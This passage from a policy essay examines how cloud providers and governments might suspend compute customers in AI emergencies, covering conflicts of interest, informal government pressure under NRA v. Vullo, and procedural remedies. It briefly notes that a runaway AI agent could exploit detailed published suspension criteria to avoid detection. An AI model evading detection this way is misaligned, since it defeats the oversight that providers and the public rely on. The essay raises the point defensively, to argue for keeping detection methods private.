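A chip maker that invests in its customers has a conflict of interest when it enforces rules against them. NVIDIA owns shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that buys its chips. If NVIDIA's main penalty for breaking its location-checking rules is to refuse new orders, it would lose sales and some of the value of its investment by punishing CoreWeave. A government can have the same conflict. Protect the Stack notes that the Kenyan government owns 35 percent of the telecommunications company Safaricom, so the company's customers might have trouble telling a business decision from an official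 one.

### Pressure that leaves no order to challenge

Governments can also press a provider to cut off a customer. In 2010, US officials publicly condemned Amazon for hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting it, which Balkin attributes to the pressure. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. Because Amazon had contractual grounds of its own, outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right.

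Balkin describes how governments can use this ambiguity. An official tells a company that something violates the company's terms and asks it to act. Because those terms apply worldwide, the official may achieve more than a national law would allow. The customer also has no government order to challenge.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) sets a limit in the United States. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief regulator of insurers and banks. It alleged that she had pressed those companies to stop doing business with it and had offered to go easier on Lloyd's, an insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

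All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. They assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so they did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone. Officials may still criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that courts must distinguish persuasion from coercion case by case.

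The National Rifle Association never got the chance to prove its claims, because the Second Circuit dismissed them in July 2025. It ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law clearly prohibited what they did. The court thought the law had not been clear about regulatory action aimed at "the nonexpressive conduct of third parties", according to a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

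This matters for AI emergencies because renting out GPUs also expresses nothing. Suppose an official falsely tells a cloud company that a critic's website is an AI agent's server. The critic could rely on *Vullo* if there were proof that the official threatened the company. A company running an unpopular but harmless AI model might have a much weaker claim, because it would first have to persuade a court that stopping the model punished its speech. A customer without a free-speech claim loses one of the best legal protections against secret pressure, at the same time as the provider gains a stronger reason to act.

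### Remedies and the problems they answer

| Remedy | Main problem it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Arbitrary or unequal decisions | Whether the facts met the criteria |
| Logs of evidence and government contacts | Hidden pressure and reasons invented afterward | Anything the company leaves out |
| Outside review | Companies judging their own actions | Service lost before the ruling |
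| Time limits | Suspensions that continue because nobody looks at them | Harm in the first hours |
| Shared decisions | One company's mistake or financial interest | Delay, and mistakes that both parties make |

Overly detailed published criteria could help an agent avoid detection. A provider can publish the conditions for a suspension, such as an ongoing intrusion from its machines, and keep its detection methods private. Klonick's example of the photograph shows why the provider also needs to log its decisions. A reviewer could compare how the provider treated a small customer and a famous one only if it had recorded both decisions.

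Some reviews have to come after the suspension. Balkin draws on the Manila Principles, a 2015 proposal by civil society groups, which call for an explanation and a hearing before a company removes content. Under the principles, if that is impractical, the company must explain its decision and review it as soon as it can. Balkin was writing about social media and search companies, but the exception also suits emergency suspensions. He also suggests making fair procedure a condition of legal protection rather than a direct legal duty, which would reduce the constitutional objections in the United States.

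Requiring a second party to agree to a suspension is the best protection against a conflict of interest, provided that party has no stake in the developer or its rivals. But it lets more agents that should be suspended keep running. Suppose one reviewer approves a suspension for 10 percent of false reports and 90 percent of true ones. Two such reviewers who judge independently and must agree would approve 1 percent of false reports and 81 percent of true ones. They would approve more false reports if both relied on the same misleading evidence.

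A second approval makes sense only when a mistake would hurt many people. In the invented case, the cloud company's engineer could block the agent's 200 GPUs without approval and tell an outside reviewer within the hour. Before suspending the reseller's whole account, the engineer would need approval from an on-call reviewer who could ask the hospitals what they would lose.
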